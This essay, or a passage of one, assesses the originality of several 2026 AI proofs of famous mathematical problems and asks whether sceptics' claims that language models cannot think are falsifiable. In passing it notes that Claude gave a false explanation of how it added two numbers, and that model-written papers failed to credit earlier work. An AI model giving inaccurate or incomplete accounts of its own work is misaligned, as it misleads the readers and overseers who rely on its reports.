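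Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of increasing the degree, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Much of the rest came from earlier work. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable sequences of fields, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly credit such work. If a person left out these references, she says, we would assume they hadn't known of the work and had found the ideas independently. We can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it.

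Experts described the result's novelty differently. Arul Shankar concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". These views are compatible if Bubeck is talking about the tools and Shankar about the idea of using them this way on this problem.

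### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Imagine the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If it takes k yes-or-no choices to specify the hints, and t units of time to work out the proof from them, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

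because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten choices would mean about 1,000 possibilities, and thirty would mean about a billion.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. This hint settles only one choice, but it counts for more than that because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Later hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and to use fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture would have needed a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas. He calls this wild speculation and says he lacks the background in number theory to assess the unit distance proof in detail, but he would have recommended that proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

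A short set of hints doesn't mean anyone was likely to find the proof. According to Bloom, finding it would have taken a good mathematician who spent a lot of time on the problem, seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, believed in generalising Erdős's construction and knew the right number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Wood thinks a team of the right experts could have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble the team. Most of the originality therefore lies in the direction the model chose and in its persistence, not in the individual steps.

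People can follow this proof. The nine mathematicians' version is a few pages long, and one of them, Victor Wang, says it requires at most about a year of graduate-level number theory.

### A new code for Unique Games

Subhash Khot's Unique Games conjecture is about equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 after p − 1. Some sets of equations conflict. For example, if x − y = 1 and y − z = 1, then x − z must be 2, so the equation x − z = 1 fails. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because you can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others. The conjecture is that when up to 99% of the equations can hold together, satisfying even 1% of them is NP-hard for large enough p, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

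OpenAI released its model's proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the proof impossible to read without help from an AI, and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

In this kind of proof, a code represents a proposed solution with so much repetition that a test can detect most mistakes by reading only a few symbols. For Unique Games, the test is limited to two symbols because each equation has two unknowns. Earlier attempts used the long code or the Hadamard code, and both failed. The Hadamard code records, for every possible group of bits in a message, whether the group contains an odd number of 1s. A three-bit message has eight possible groups, including the empty one, so it becomes eight bits.

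Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot, other leading experts and an OpenAI model. In a talk announcement that Aaronson (2026) reprints in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she still described the innovation as a new code, but now called it "Hadamard with a noise test". A noise test compares the symbols at one position and a slightly altered position. Specialists had known the Hadamard code for decades without finding a way to make it work here, which counts against the argument a sceptic could draw from the new name, that the model had only combined familiar things. Moshkovitz's judgement is also much stronger evidence of novelty than the ratings of research proposals, because she knew the earlier attempts in detail and made the same judgement both before and after she understood the construction.

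People had posed the problem and developed the general plan of such proofs, and the model supplied the code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Moshkovitz suspects there may also be a proof based on a more natural code, which would make the model's choice look less like the obvious next step for any expert.

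In November, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture on the proof but didn't reach the analysis showing that the test catches false solutions. Aaronson reports that experts are writing more readable versions of the proof.

### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000.

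Alpöge has written an account of how he and Claude proved it. He chose the problem, which he had been planning to work on since he was a student, and supplied the starting point, a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them itself new. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument relies on a function being zero several times over at the same point, which mathematicians detect by differentiating the function. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

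The simplified setting led the pair to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric kind of function into another. Each lift could partly replace one repeated zero. Claude then suggested chaining together √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

From there, Claude did much of the work in an area that Alpöge says he has little mastery of. He apologises that his description of some parts paraphrases Claude's summary and might make no sense. So Alpöge supplied the problem, the first combination of ideas and much of the direction, while Claude supplied at least one surprising step and most of the technical execution. The only source for this is Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline in his account. However, mathematicians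 don't usually gain by admitting that they can't explain parts of their best result, which is some reason to believe him.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein ran four kinds of check and found no errors. But his 265-page guide for human readers derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

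The number of lines in the proof is a poor measure of how many ideas it contains. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that its system needed 14,831 lines of Lean for the unit distance proof, while another system used roughly 33,000. Within days of the Riemann announcement, a team at Anthropic working with Claude had cut that proof to about 300,000 lines, by McBurnett's count. Alpöge expects it to be simplified much further. Until then, it will be hard to tell which of Claude's steps were deep rather than just long.

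### Five pages on invariant subspaces

A rotation of ordinary space moves most lines but keeps its axis in place. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace, because the rotation maps it into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every continuous linear operation on a Hilbert space, where a vector can be an infinite list of complex numbers, also has an invariant subspace. Take the operation that shifts a list one place to the right and puts a 0 at the front. It keeps no line in place, but it turns every list that starts with 0 into another list that starts with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace. To show that the answer is no, someone had to find an operation whose only invariant subspaces are the trivial ones, the zero vector alone and the whole space.

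On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that constructs a counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture in a Hilbert space. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The hope of finding a counterexample wasn't new, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built them in other kinds of space in the 1970s and 1980s, but this was the first that works in a Hilbert space.

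The paper is only five pages long, but that is no reason to think its idea is trivial. In the remarks on the unit distance problem, Daniel Litt mentions that short, clever arguments eventually settled two well-known conjectures, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. He suggests that such solutions stay hidden when specialists share a mistaken belief or don't know the relevant ideas from another field. Five pages are also much easier to study than 17 million lines of code, so experts should soon be able to say where the argument's ingredients came from.

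### Combination, exploration or transformation?

All four results fit Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds of creativity better than the transformational kind, which changes the rules of a style or theory.

| Result | Closest kind | Reason | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Combinational | It uses advanced number theory to arrange points in a plane | Bloom calls it a natural generalisation of Erdős's construction, which would make it exploratory |
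| Unique Games | Exploratory | It puts a new code into a familiar kind of proof | If the code changes how people design such proofs, it may count as transformational |
| Riemann hypothesis | Combinational | It joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts | People may find a new concept in it once they understand it |
| Invariant subspaces | Exploratory | It finds an object that existing definitions already allowed | Its construction may turn out to depend on an idea from a distant field |

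None of the 2026 results clearly refutes Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that agents built on language models can't transform a domain. They say that transformation requires moving along a dimension that isn't on the existing map. The unit distance proof comes close in one respect, because the model let the degree of the number field grow, while Erdős's construction kept it fixed. But number theorists had varied the degree for decades, so this dimension was new only to the problem. The Unique Games code is a better candidate for a transformation, and experts will be able to judge it by what they do with it.

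Falling short of transformation wouldn't make these results unoriginal, since most human mathematics does too.

### One prompt and 4,000 problems

The Unique Games proof was part of a release of 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. This limits how much a person could have contributed to a typical solution. Somebody chose the problem, stated it precisely and perhaps said which answer people expected. That information is useful but contains very little of a long proof, and for the unit distance problem the expected answer was wrong. Alpöge, by contrast, worked with Claude for weeks, so a typical October result is better evidence of what a model can originate by itself, although the Riemann hypothesis is much more famous.

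The success rate was 372 out of about 4,000, or roughly 9%. The failures don't make the successes less original, just as a mathematician's abandoned projects don't count against her best theorem. Repeated success is also evidence of the ability that Pearson and colleagues require for creativity, because several hundred solutions could not be a fluke.

The rate is a much weaker measure of how good the model is at mathematics in general, because it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and counts progress as well as full solutions. It also depends on how many of the proofs are right. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check.

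Even so, a success rate is much more informative than a list of successes. In August, OpenAI announced ten results and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success. Wood likewise pointed out that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

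A company that tries thousands of problems may solve only those that happen to suit its model. The Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to this worry because people had named it as the result to watch for before an AI solved it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Is it insight or only search?

Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems, whereas a person chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Trying many problems is different from trying many ideas on one problem, and it doesn't affect whether a particular solution is original. If a thousand mathematicians each try a different problem and one succeeds, we don't call her idea unoriginal because the others failed.

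Searching through ideas is more relevant, because some philosophers deny that mechanically trying every combination is creative. Gowers felt relieved when he learned that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one without deep insight, by trying lots of things until it got lucky. He stresses that he isn't saying this happened.

The model's written reasoning suggests that it searched selectively, as a good mathematician does. According to Shankar, it ran quickly through a vast array of ideas from many parts of mathematics, then developed the crucial one quite methodically. Written reasoning can leave out what decided an answer, but this record fits the result. People also try many ideas that fail, and Tsimerman thinks AI's advantage may be that it can explore difficult territory for longer without being overwhelmed.

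In August, Gowers commented that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (reproduced in mjtsai, 2026, *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*). The invariant subspace result fits this pattern. Several results from October and November don't, because no single example could have established them.

One of these results concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is fairly quick to compute for large grids, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI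 each released a proof of this conjecture on the same day in November. Such a proof has to rule out every fast method of computing the permanent, including methods nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's model also settled how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. In October, the model found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, if we ignore constant factors. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) calls the approach completely different from earlier ones. In November, the model proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Many experts had expected that the exponent could be lowered to 2. Aaronson writes that he had never expected any proof of a limit above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP,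 the most famous open problem in computer science.

Luck is a poor explanation for these proofs, though they don't show that the models search in the same way as people. In Gowers's terms, a sceptic would have to show that models need to try far more hints than people to reach the same proof. He looked for signs of this in the model's reasoning on the unit distance problem and saw nothing obvious, though he allows that a lot of hidden work may lie behind each written step.

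### Who asked the question?

Human mathematicians posed all of these problems, so the proofs aren't evidence that a model can ask a good question. The proofs can still be original, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was, even though he didn't pose the problem.

Solving a famous problem also involves posing smaller ones. Erdős asked how many pairs there could be. The model had to come up with the further question of whether number fields of increasing degree would produce more pairs, which nobody had given it. According to Alon and colleagues, its reasoning at one point included the idea that the enormous degree of some examples might be a source of counterexamples instead of a nuisance.

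### Results that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object that AI companies use these problems as benchmarks. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, the medallists see solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for understanding. A solution usually brings a new insight or method, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

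This is mainly an objection to the value of the results and to how companies produce them. The medallists say that even if an AI's ideas are correct and new, they won't come alive unless mathematicians develop them. One of their complaints does concern originality. They say that companies have announced results too hastily to credit earlier work, which raises problems of plagiarism. As with the unit distance paper, the remedy is to trace each idea to its source and count what remains as the model's contribution.

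Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs similarly. The comparison is reasonable, but people wrote the classification, so each part of it once had someone who understood it, which isn't yet true of the Riemann proof.

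De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and deny that such results are proofs, because people can't yet share and follow them. They argue that a proof should give you reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since you can in principle check the proof yourself. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the quite different formal definition to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The Riemann proof meets Hilbert's definition but not De Toffoli and Duede's, because nearly everyone who believes it currently relies on a computer's check.

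Their definition captures something mathematicians want, but they apply it too broadly when they suggest that none of the AI proofs has given people insight. Nine mathematicians understood the unit distance proof well enough to simplify and generalise it. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had improved our understanding of geometry, because it shows that number theory has more to offer there than people suspected. He also thought some specialists would be disappointed that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the proof had already inspired further work by August.

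A proof can also become intelligible without any change in where its ideas came from. If people manage to write a readable version of the Riemann proof, it will satisfy De Toffoli and Duede's definition. The chain of √X theta lifts will then be easier to appreciate, but no more original than when Claude suggested it.

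## Could any evidence refute the claim that language models cannot think or create?

Some people who have seen the proofs of 2026 still say that language models can't think or have original ideas. They could be right, because we can't learn everything about a process from the correct proof it produced. But if they cite models' failures as evidence for their view, they should be able to say which successes would count against it.

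### Black swans

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it, although no number of white swans could prove it. Einstein's theory of gravity made a riskier prediction about how far the sun would bend starlight. Astronomers measured this during the eclipse of 1919 and could have found that the theory was wrong.

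Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Suppose one man pushes a child into a river and another jumps in to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both men, neither man's behaviour is evidence for it.

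One thinking model would refute the claim that no language model can think, just as one black swan would refute the claim that no swan is black. But unlike with swans, people don't agree on how to recognise thinking, so it is easy to make the claim about models in a form that no evidence could refute.

Sometimes the denial is too vague for evidence to refute. In *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, a poem about the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, Davis makes one clear objection and one vague one. The first is that AI programs can't read the problems as written and need a person to translate them into special notation. That stopped being true in 2025, when a Google DeepMind model took the contest under the same conditions as the students. The second is that no machine has shown any sign of intuition. Davis admits that "we don't have a good theory to explain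 what that might mean". Until somebody says what a machine with intuition could do, no result can show that a machine has it.

A denial can also be true by definition. If "thinking" means something that only living things do, "no language model thinks" is true in the same way as "no bachelor is married", and examining models could not refute it.

Finally, people can start with a testable claim and revise it after each failure. Someone who claims that all swans are white can respond to a black swan by saying that it isn't a real swan. This might be reasonable if the bird turns out to be a goose. But if they would say the same about any black bird, observing birds can no longer refute their claim.

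### Gilestro's seven tests

Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which someone decides in advance that a certain kind of thing can't be intelligent. When it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, they call the behavior imitation so they can keep their original view. He proposes seven tests for spotting the trap.

| Test | What to ask a sceptic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
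| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result would, or results stop counting once a model achieves them |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality something nobody could observe? | The sceptic accepts that the behaviour matches but denies the "essence" |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow just from what kind of thing this is? | The conclusion would be the same whatever the evidence |
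| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines and living things face different standards |
| Goalposts | Did you change your criterion after a model met it? | The sceptic dismisses a test they used to accept |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works, not to what it does? | The sceptic dismisses a success because of the process behind it |
| Contamination | Do you think learning from others disqualifies it? | Training counts against a model, but education doesn't count against a person |

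Gilestro thinks that failing any of the first three is enough to show that someone is in the trap. Failing one of the other four is not enough, because a single objection of that kind may be sound. For example, it is reasonable to check whether a model has seen the answer to a test question. Researchers who tried Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 of Erdős's problems searched its reasoning for "subconscious plagiarism" before describing five solutions as apparently new. It is less reasonable to dismiss every success because the model has studied similar problems. In a discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, someone who had met several human gold medallists expected that most had read dozens of books of olympiad problems.

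Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772, printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He didn't say what an African would have to write for him to call them a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in the debate about AI.

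He also uses probability to explain what is wrong with an invisible essence. The rule for updating a belief on a new result is

new odds = old odds × P(result if the model understands) / P(result if it doesn't)

Suppose you start out 1% sure that a model really understands, and you see three independent results that are each five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. The first raises the probability to about 5%, the second to 20% and the third to 56%. But if real understanding makes no difference to what a model does or to what we could find inside it, every result is equally likely either way, and you would stay 1% sure however many results you saw.

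This argument shows that anyone who denies that models have such an essence can't have based the denial on evidence about models. It doesn't prove that no such essence exists. Gilestro limits the argument to intelligence and leaves consciousness open.

A sceptic can avoid the trap by naming a criterion. Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving as they have over the past five years, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. The criterion must be:

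1. operational, so that somebody could in principle run the test and measure the outcome;
2. consistent, so that a person or an animal who met it would also count as intelligent;
3. specified in advance, with a commitment to accept the result.

### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". He accepts that language models process texts with extraordinary success, and that their output is often indistinguishable from a person's. But he says they do this "while lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". Gilestro sets out the argument as follows:

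1. Intelligence requires processing meanings.
2. Language models work statistically, "on the formal structure, and not on the meaning" of texts.
3. So language models have no intelligence.

Gilestro objects that Floridi never describes an observation that would show a model working on meaning. Floridi can attribute a model's good answers to sophisticated statistics, and any meaning readers find in them to "semantic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Gilestro concludes that the argument works as a tautology and fails all three of his main tests.

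Floridi's argument needs independent support for its second premise. Its fault isn't that the conclusion follows from the premises, because that is true of every valid argument. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, it must be white, but we can still look at the bird and give up a premise if it isn't white. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender supplied a test for the second premise.

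If a representation's meaning is what it stands for, then the experiment that replaced Claude's representation of Texas with its representation of California is evidence against the second premise, because Claude's answer changed to fit California. If meaning also requires contact with the world through perception and action, we should look at models that control cameras and robots. Floridi could choose either test or propose a better one.

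According to Gilestro, Floridi's 2023 paper supported its verdict by citing models' brittleness, their mistakes in simple mathematics and their failure to pass the Turing test. Models have since overcome several of these problems. If the failures were evidence that models don't process meaning, Floridi should now be less confident in the verdict, and if they were only illustrations, they never supported it.

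### Goats after the apocalypse

The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne defend a form of the denial that is easier to test. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down the answers. In their view, "the intelligence is in the humans", and models fail as soon as they are given a new kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing.

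Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. You choose door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to B. You should switch, because your first choice had a one in three chance of being right, so the car is behind B two times out of three.

In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although a contestant could have seen the car. About a year later, models were getting this version right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed it online or because developers had corrected the answer by hand.

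In April 2025, they tried a new version of the game, played by survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models said that the contestant should switch. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with A, which hides a goat two times out of three.

The comparison wasn't quite fair. Collins and Thorne first explained the original problem and its solution to the people but not to the models. They also discarded four of the 14 human answers, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. The models missed the point about goats, but at least two of the ten remaining people wrongly said the odds were 50:50.

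Collins and Thorne expect that if people read and discuss their paper, models will handle the apocalypse version of the puzzle differently in a year or two, and they say in advance that this won't show better reasoning. That claim follows from their theory, though it may look like an excuse. Anyone can still test the theory by writing another puzzle, keeping it off the internet and seeing how models do.

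Collins had already tried something similar. He made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, so that a contestant could tell where they were. ChatGPT "handled this version perfectly", and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Their theory has trouble explaining the result unless somebody had already written about such a version, but we would expect it if the model had learned to consider what the contestant could perceive.

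The proofs of 2026 are a bigger problem, since nobody had already written down the answers. Collins and Thorne allow an exception for "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress takes time and resources but not creativity. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but experts called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture ingenious, so it is hard to argue that it needed no creativity. Collins and Thorne would make their claim unfalsifiable if they decided that mathematics must be hypernormal because a model had succeeded at it. The proofs are strong evidence against them if they instead judge mathematics by how people did it before 2026.

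### When a better score is an "illusion"

Gilestro also criticises *The Simulation of Judgment in LLMs*, in which Loru and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance. The paper described the models' performance as an "illusion of knowledge" because they relied on associations between words. It described the non-experts as using "different and less consistent indicators".

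Gilestro is right to call this a double standard if it means the people were judging and the models weren't. But it is reasonable to ask how the models rated the outlets. They may have read what others say about each one, which would help them rate the BBC but not a website that opened yesterday. An objection like this is useful because it predicts where the models will fail, so we could test it by asking them to rate new outlets that nobody has reviewed. If they still agreed with the experts, they couldn't be relying on reputation.

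### From chess to the Mathematical Olympiad

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players. Aaronson parodies people who treated chess as the height of human strategy until Deep Blue won, then said they had always known a computer would win and that Go was the infinitely deeper game. After AlphaGo won, they said they had always known a computer would win at Go too, and asked to be woken when an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it is called the AI effect. One version is Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, which says that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

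Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who wrote the poem about the Olympiad, bet Aaronson $100 that no AI would earn a gold medal there by 4 December 2026. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. The competition's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and called its solutions "astonishing in many respects", according to Courthouse News. Aaronson reports in *Updates!* that he won the bet.

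The bet met all three of Gilestro's conditions. People take the same exam, the judges award points, and the two men had agreed on the deadline. But the bet was only about whether an AI would win a medal, so Davis could lose it without changing his mind about whether AI can think.

Soon afterwards, Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the result "awfully impressive". They also pointed out that 26 students had scored higher, and that the contest doesn't test the most important skills in original research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which they called "pure fantasy". Ten months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Davis and Marcus had named original research as the harder test before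 a model passed it, so the 2026 results count against their forecast in a way the medal didn't.

Other assessments went out of date even faster. In January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Daniel Litt rated the models of the time at about the level of contest problems. In August, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but accepted that they were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both assessments described what models could do at the time, not what they could ever do, so neither was a case of moving the goalposts.

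### A question like the Riemann hypothesis

Less than a week after news of that proof, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He jokes that the same colleague will one day call building a swarm of solar collectors around the sun trivial engineering, and say that real intelligence would mean colonising the Milky Way.

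Häggström also explains why AI can't yet meet the colleague's standard. A question becomes as famous as the Riemann hypothesis only after mathematicians have spent years working on it and finding out what depends on it. The best models have been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year, so even if one of them had posed a question that good in June, nobody would know yet.

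The standard also fails Gilestro's consistency test, because hardly any mathematicians have posed a question comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, and we don't conclude that the rest have no creativity. The complaint still has some merit, because people chose the famous problems that models solved in 2026, and choosing a good problem is a large part of research. A fairer test would compare models' questions with those of ordinary professional mathematicians.

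We don't know whether the colleague had ever accepted another criterion, and disagreeing with someone else's criterion is not moving the goalposts. Aaronson's parody describes a whole culture, in which one person may have cared about chess and another about Go. People who once treated the Turing test as a serious threshold should explain why they changed their minds if they dismissed it when GPT-4.5 passed a version of it. Block doesn't need to, because he had rejected the test decades earlier and given his reasons.

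Häggström's own prediction shows how to avoid this kind of dispute. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he said he would bet on AI. A video of the seminar records the exchange, so nobody has to rely on his memory.

### A thesis about every contest

Aaronson claims that it is only a matter of years before AI of the current kind matches or beats the best human performance at any game or contest that meets three conditions. The rules must be suitably objective, the contest must not have been designed specifically to tell humans from machines, and an AI must be able to have enough examples of play. He calls the claim falsifiable "despite the inclusion of several weasel phrases".

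The weakest part of the thesis is "a matter of years", because a defender could always ask for more time. A limit, such as ten years from the first serious attempt, would make the thesis easier to refute. The thesis also requires AI to match the best people. The 2025 Olympiad models didn't, since five students got full marks and the models did not.

The thesis doesn't cover everything that people value. Aaronson contrasts it with "just seeing" that the axioms of set theory are consistent, which the physicist Roger Penrose believes humans can do and computers can't. Aaronson doesn't know how anyone could measure success at this, or at really tasting a strawberry. A machine could always say it had done either.

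### Deutsch and quantum gravity

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has said publicly what would change his mind. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a brain is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory, so an artificial computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, including think. But he doesn't think that handling new situations is enough for creativity. A wolf chasing a rabbit avoids trees in a pattern it has never seen before, and Deutsch attributes this to a very sophisticated program in its genes. He thinks that people telling a story about a wolf round a fire are doing something no animal can do. He regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

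The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". On this view, a system that only turns prompts into output isn't thinking in the human way, however good the output is.

Deutsch discussed this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, the date given in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Altman added that it would still look like the output of a language model, as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*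 reports. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

Unlike Häggström's colleague, Deutsch committed to a criterion in advance. He also agreed not to dismiss the result because of the mechanism that produced it. The 2026 proofs don't meet his criterion because people chose the problems, so he can consistently remain unconvinced by them.

Requiring a model to meet this criterion would be unfair. No human has solved quantum gravity either, so a model's failure to do so would not be evidence either way. A model's explanation of why it chose the problem may also be false, as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was. We could strengthen the test by leaving a model running without an assigned problem, recording everything it tries, and examining its internal states for what led to its choice. We would also need to decide beforehand whether telling it to "find an important problem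 and solve it" counts as assigning one.

### When it is right to drop a criterion

Sceptics were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything else. Its win showed that a machine can play chess well without the broadly useful abilities that many people had assumed the game required.

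We can still treat chess as some evidence of intelligence in people without applying a double standard. Few people play chess well without also being good at other kinds of planning, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can. Under the odds formula, the same performance is therefore stronger evidence about a person than about a machine. Hussain and colleagues ask for "consistent goalposts", but this should mean weighing evidence by the same rule, which can give different results for different systems.

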